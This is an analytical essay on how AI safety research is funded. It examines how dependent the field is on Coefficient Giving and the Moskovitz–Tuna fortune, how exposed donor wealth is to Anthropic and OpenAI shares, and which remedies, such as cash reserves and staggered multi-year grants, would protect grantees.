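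Applying to several funders has become easier. Mowshowitz says that applicants to Lightcone Commons answer only four questions, and its evaluators can recommend an organisation that never applied. The platform's founders complain that people seeking grants elsewhere often have to reframe a project for dozens of funders. This is plausible, though the founders are promoting an alternative. Reframing does little harm unless it changes the research, which it largely did not when Licklider presented Project MAC to the military as a command-and-control programme.

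The funders' reply is fairly convincing for a small project but weaker for an organisation that needs millions of dollars a year, particularly since Moskovitz's money also supports SFF and Lightcone Commons.

### Comparing funded and refused proposals

A list of grants shows which proposals a funder chose but not which it rejected. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, 40 of them on evaluations, and funds 30, of which 20 are on evaluations. It has funded half of the evaluation proposals but only one in six of the others, raising the share on evaluations from 40 per cent of proposals to 67 per cent of grants. If 67 of the 100 proposals had been on evaluations, the same grants would have matched the applicants' own mix, and a researcher would then need to check whether the funder's call for proposals had produced that mix.

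Independent reviewers could score the proposals with the names removed to test how much the choice of people matters. If well-connected applicants won funding more often than others with equal scores, their connections would be a likely reason, although a good record can also justify supporting someone.

To measure how far researchers adapt their proposals to funders, an investigator would need to ask them in confidence, before a call for proposals opens, what they would do with an unrestricted grant. The investigator could then compare their answers with what they propose. Comparing the versions of a project that one person sends to different funders would also help.

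The strongest test would be to spend two or three years following applicants who narrowly missed a grant. The funder had little influence on what was researched if most of them did the planned work with other money, and a great deal if they switched to its favoured topics or left the field. Applicants near the cut-off are the best to compare, because other funders might also have rejected clearly weak proposals.

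SFF could probably run much of this study on its 2026 round, which had about 200 proposals and led to 115 recommended grants. Its recommenders gave numerical values to many of the proposals, and its software records every edit they make. SFC would need the applicants' consent to share the proposals, and the study would still miss people who never applied.

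## Whether AI safety could replace its largest funder

The funders on Manifund's list other than Coefficient Giving expect to give about $852 million in 2026, about 50% more than the $566 million that the whole list, including Coefficient, gave in 2025. However, the $852 million is already meant for other work, some of it comes from Moskovitz, and much of it is still only planned. If Coefficient and Good Ventures stopped giving tomorrow, their grantees could probably replace only a small part of the lost funding within a year.

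### A year without Coefficient

Some of the other funders pass on the same couple's money, including about $34 million from Moskovitz through SFF and Lightcone Commons. BlueDot received a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient in 2025. In September 2026 it took over Coefficient's career-change programme, with another grant to support it. BlueDot has raised $71 million in all, so it would not have to close immediately, but a cautious test should count its $11 million of grants as lost too.

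| Money left in 2026 | Manifund's figures, $ million | Lower figures, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Other funders' expected giving | 852 | 482 |
| After removing money from Moskovitz and Coefficient | 807 | 437 |
| Part held by funders that take general applications | 97 | 97 |

The lower figures allow for the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Astralis and Macroscopic giving less than they plan to. In that case, the remaining funders would together give less than all the listed funders gave in 2025.

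Funders do not always give as much as they announce or are expected to give. In an earlier edition of its list, Manifund expected $350 million from Longview in 2026, and in the current one it expects $200 million. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund says this money seems not to have arrived, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. By late September the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million for all its programmes but paid out only about $200 million.

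Budgets have grown with the money, so the 2025 total is also the wrong baseline. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to plan for more computing power and higher salaries. Its new grant to Epoch AI is about $23 million a year, up from an average of less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. An organisation that has hired on that scale can't return to its 2025 budget without dismissing people. On Manifund's figures, losing Coefficient would remove 54 per cent of the field's 2026 funding.

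The remaining $807 million isn't spare either. If the other funders redirected a fifth of it to Coefficient's former grantees, they would replace about 16 per cent of Coefficient's $1 billion, and their own grantees would lose that money.

Many of the other funders also want different work. Astralis focuses on Asia and Europe, and the OpenAI Foundation's AI programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity and young people as well as model safety. Neither accepts unsolicited applications for AI safety work, and Macroscopic doesn't reply to most proposals. A researcher who lost a Coefficient grant could apply freely only to the funders behind the $97 million. Competition for small grants is already stiff. On the platform grantmaking.ai, a $1 million round that closed in July 2026 drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but only 33 received money.

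The damage would be smaller if Coefficient closed but Good Ventures kept its fortune and its interest in AI. Longview or a new organisation could hire Coefficient's staff and recommend the same grants. Without those staff, the 65 or so people at the other funders would each have to move $28 million, rather than the roughly $13 million they already expect to move. That would be difficult, but a field can find new grantmakers faster than a new donor.

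### Where the donors' wealth comes from

A replacement funder is useful only if it still has money when Good Ventures doesn't, which is less likely if both funders' wealth depends on the same companies.

Moskovitz made his first fortune at Facebook, now Meta, and later built Asana, a project management business worth about $3 billion according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). In November 2025, Forbes India put his personal wealth at $11 billion, with about $10 billion more in Good Ventures and a further sum in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that pay out on the donor's recommendation. It is unclear how much of this is still in Meta shares. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a weak source, says Bloomberg stopped counting his Meta stake in May 2025 because recent filings no longer confirmed it.

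The couple's Anthropic stake has become a substantial part of the total. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a New York Times article according to which the stake is worth billions and is held by a nonprofit that their spokesman declined to name. A year earlier, Forbes had estimated it at $500 million. Anthropic's share price rose from $14.10 in its September 2025 funding round to $83 at the listing, so the stake may now be worth about $3 billion.

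Tallinn's wealth is harder to trace. In his published pledge for 2020–2024, he tied his minimum giving to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. Moskovitz bought his Anthropic shares in a 2021 funding round that Tallinn led. Anthropic's announcement of the round also named Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, as investors. If all four kept their shares, these apparently separate sources of AI safety money depend partly on Anthropic's value.

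The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends almost entirely on the value of OpenAI. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140 billion in OpenAI shares and $27 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025.

Anthropic's founders and employees may become the largest new source of funding. Besides the founders' $112 billion pledge, other employees have promised shares to charity, and the company gives up to three more for each share they donate. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimates of $23 billion from employees and $53 billion from the company's match. A separate Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 5 per cent of the company, or about $80 billion.

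### If AI companies lost half their value

The table shows what would happen to each source of funding if shares in Anthropic and OpenAI fell by half. The first two rows assume that Moskovitz and Tuna have $21 billion outside Anthropic and $3 billion in it. The table omits Tallinn because there is no usable figure for his holdings.

| Source | Before, $ billion | After, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna, other assets unchanged | 24 | 22.5 |
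| Moskovitz and Tuna, other assets down by a third | 24 | 15.5 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 167 | 84 |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 112 | 56 |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | 76 | 38 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 80 | 40 |

The possible replacements would therefore lose a larger share of their wealth than the current funder. Even in the worse case, Moskovitz and Tuna could give $2 billion a year for more than seven years without any investment returns. Coefficient expected to give roughly that much across all causes in 2026. A slump would be more likely to make Coefficient cautious, as in 2022, than to close it.

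In theory the newer donors could also afford to fund AI safety after a slump. The OpenAI Foundation would need little more than 1 per cent of its remaining $84 billion to match Coefficient's $1 billion for a year, but it would have difficulty turning its shares into cash. OpenAI has said it may list its shares in 2027, but Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* that analysts expect it to face new hurdles after Anthropic's listing absorbed so much investor money. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. A slump could delay their gifts as well as reduce them.

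The National's *Anthropic's post-IPO slide shows hype not enough to ease AI investor fears* (2026) reports that Anthropic fell 8.5 per cent and the Nasdaq Composite index 5.3 per cent on the day after Anthropic's debut in November 2026, and that bitcoin reached its lowest price in more than two years on the following day. Meta, the original source of Moskovitz's wealth, was down by only about 3 per cent during that Friday's trading, according to *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Two days of trading are little evidence of how closely these assets move together over a year, but the pattern fits the table, since all of them fell and Meta fell less than Anthropic.

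A slump would have some benefits. AI companies might stop outbidding nonprofits for researchers, which would make safety work cheaper. As the biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman told Transformer, charities would not have to return gifts of honestly earned Anthropic shares, whereas they had to return some of FTX's money.

Coefficient could also leave for reasons unrelated to markets. In *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation said it was leaving a handful of areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants, and that it expected to give more elsewhere. The people working in those areas lost a donor who was still rich. Moskovitz gives no sign of losing interest in AI safety, and in November he said that AI was moving too fast. The new AI fortunes are a better safeguard against his departure than against a crash, because his departure would leave them intact.

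That safeguard depends on the new donors choosing AI safety. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that employees gave to charity in August 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. Since the company adds between one and three shares for each share given, employees must have given between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion. Their gifts and the match together are worth at least two and a half times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in a year. Nobody has published how much of this money will go to AI safety. By November 2025, outside donors advised by Coefficient had given more than $300 million, mostly for global health, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna*.

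Coefficient is planning for new donors who have not yet committed. It says organisations need time to hire, and it is helping them grow now so that they can use future money well. This is sensible if the money comes, but if it doesn't, the plan will leave Coefficient's grantees larger and more dependent on it.

### Universities, governments and companies

A professor with a permanent contract keeps a salary when a donor leaves, but students, research staff and computing time usually still need outside money. Philanthropy also paid to start some of the field's academic centres. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.56 million for one at the University of California, Berkeley (News 24, *Dustin Moskovitz d’Asana est optimiste sur l’IA mais préoccupé par les risques*). In 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit gave Berkeley $950,000 for safety research (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive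 for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026).

Early careers in AI safety also depend on donors. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reassesses the programme and is taking no applications in autumn 2026. Degree programmes with their own teaching budgets would be more stable support, but nobody seems to have counted those in AI safety, or the permanent posts that a university would refill. Both matter because many cybernetics programmes closed when their founders retired.

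The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a government programme with a pooled fund of more than £27 million, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Some of this apparently public support may therefore disappear in a slump that cuts private funding. The institute has not published how much each backer contributes.

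AI Forge, a joint programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA (formerly ARPA), funds research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its second call offers awards of about $1.5 million over one year, and only American universities can apply. Redwood Research's grant from Coefficient is worth about 23 such awards a year, and Redwood would have to work under a university to receive one. Agencies can also change their priorities, and Congress can change the conditions on their funding, as the BCL found.

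Some support can't be spent on salaries. The chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing power to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which it values at $250 million over five years. That would help a laboratory with a large computing bill, but not one that can't pay its staff.

AI companies can afford to spend far more on safety. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. Safety teams inside companies can also study unreleased models, which outsiders seldom can, but their employer decides what they work on and what they publish. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, so this one may understate what Anthropic would do for safety. But investors can now press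 the company to spend less on it, especially if the share price falls.

Some organisations also can't replace independent funding with money from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, and Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. If Coefficient left, these organisations could not turn to the richest donors without giving up some of their independence.

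Company support for outside research can be brief. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced $10 million for safety research in 2023 and has distributed most of it. Its fund announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

### Which remedy prevents which failure

| Remedy | Failure it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reserves | A sudden stop for any reason | They buy only months |
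| Multi-year grants paid in advance | A funder's change of mind | Many may end together |
| Endowments | A permanent departure | They tie up very large sums |
| New donors | The loss of one donor | Their wealth may fall in the same slump |
| Donors selling AI shares | A slump in AI companies | It doesn't stop a donor from leaving |

Reserves are the most flexible remedy. An organisation with reserves R, yearly costs C and other yearly income O can continue for R / (C − O) years after losing its main funder. With $6 million in reserves, yearly costs of $12 million and $3 million a year from other donors, it can continue for eight months. If it immediately cuts its yearly costs to $8 million, it can continue for just over fourteen months. Von Foerster had two years to find a replacement funder and still found none, so reserves help most when another funder already knows the work.

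A one-year reserve for everything Coefficient funds would cost $1 billion once. An endowment could pay indefinitely but would cost far more. If it spends 4 per cent of its value each year, replacing Redwood's $35 million a year would take $875 million. Replacing Coefficient's $1 billion a year would take $25 billion, slightly more than the estimated fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna. Anthropic's founders could in principle supply that much. But Coefficient thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and values money today above money in two years. On that view, it makes little sense to lock up $25 billion to spend $1 billion a year.

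Multi-year grants fall between the two. Epoch has three years of support and Redwood two, but when a grant is paid in instalments, the later ones may never arrive, as happened to the Future Fund's grantees. Coefficient made most of its global catastrophic risk grants above $20 million in 2026. If many last two or three years, they will run out in 2028 and 2029. Staggering the end dates would cost nothing and would keep many grantees from having to look for new funders at the same time.

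New donors help most if their wealth comes from outside technology. The GTR fund adds €50 million over three to seven years, but the money comes from a technology investor. Matching can also broaden a group's support, and Coefficient has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches for this purpose. But a group funded equally by Coefficient and other donors would still lose half its income if Coefficient left.

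Donors can reduce their exposure to a slump. *Most donors get risk wrong*, an essay by a donation adviser, observes that many hold the money they plan to give in a single company's stock and then give it only to the safest charities. The adviser recommends diversifying the wealth and taking risks with the grants instead. An Anthropic employee could diversify by selling some shares once the restrictions end and holding the proceeds in something unrelated to AI. Moving the shares into a donor-advised fund without selling them would keep the money committed to charity but would not protect its value.

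For most grantees, staggered grants and a year of cash reserves are probably the best use of the next spare dollar. They help whether funding is lost to a crash, a scandal or a funder's change of mind, and no one has to predict which will happen.

### Reserves, end dates and shared funders

Outsiders can't yet tell how many organisations have such protection. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says nobody outside a project can see whether it is fully funded or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. American nonprofits report their assets and spending in yearly tax filings, but these come out late and don't show how much of the cash donors have restricted to specific projects.

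For each of Coefficient's 50 largest AI safety grantees, researchers would need unrestricted cash, yearly costs, the end date of each major grant, and income from every other funder. They could then calculate how long each group would last and add up the money that would have to come from elsewhere each month. They would also need to know which funders had already investigated each group, since those funders could act fastest.

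Donors would also have to supply the percentage of their charitable assets held in Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, other technology shares and cryptocurrency. If the groups accounting for most of Coefficient's spending had enough cash for a year and a second funder whose wealth lay mainly outside AI, the field could probably survive Coefficient's departure at a smaller size. If most groups had enough cash for only three months, and their second funder was either Moskovitz, giving through SFF, or an Anthropic employee, the $852 million would offer them very little protection.
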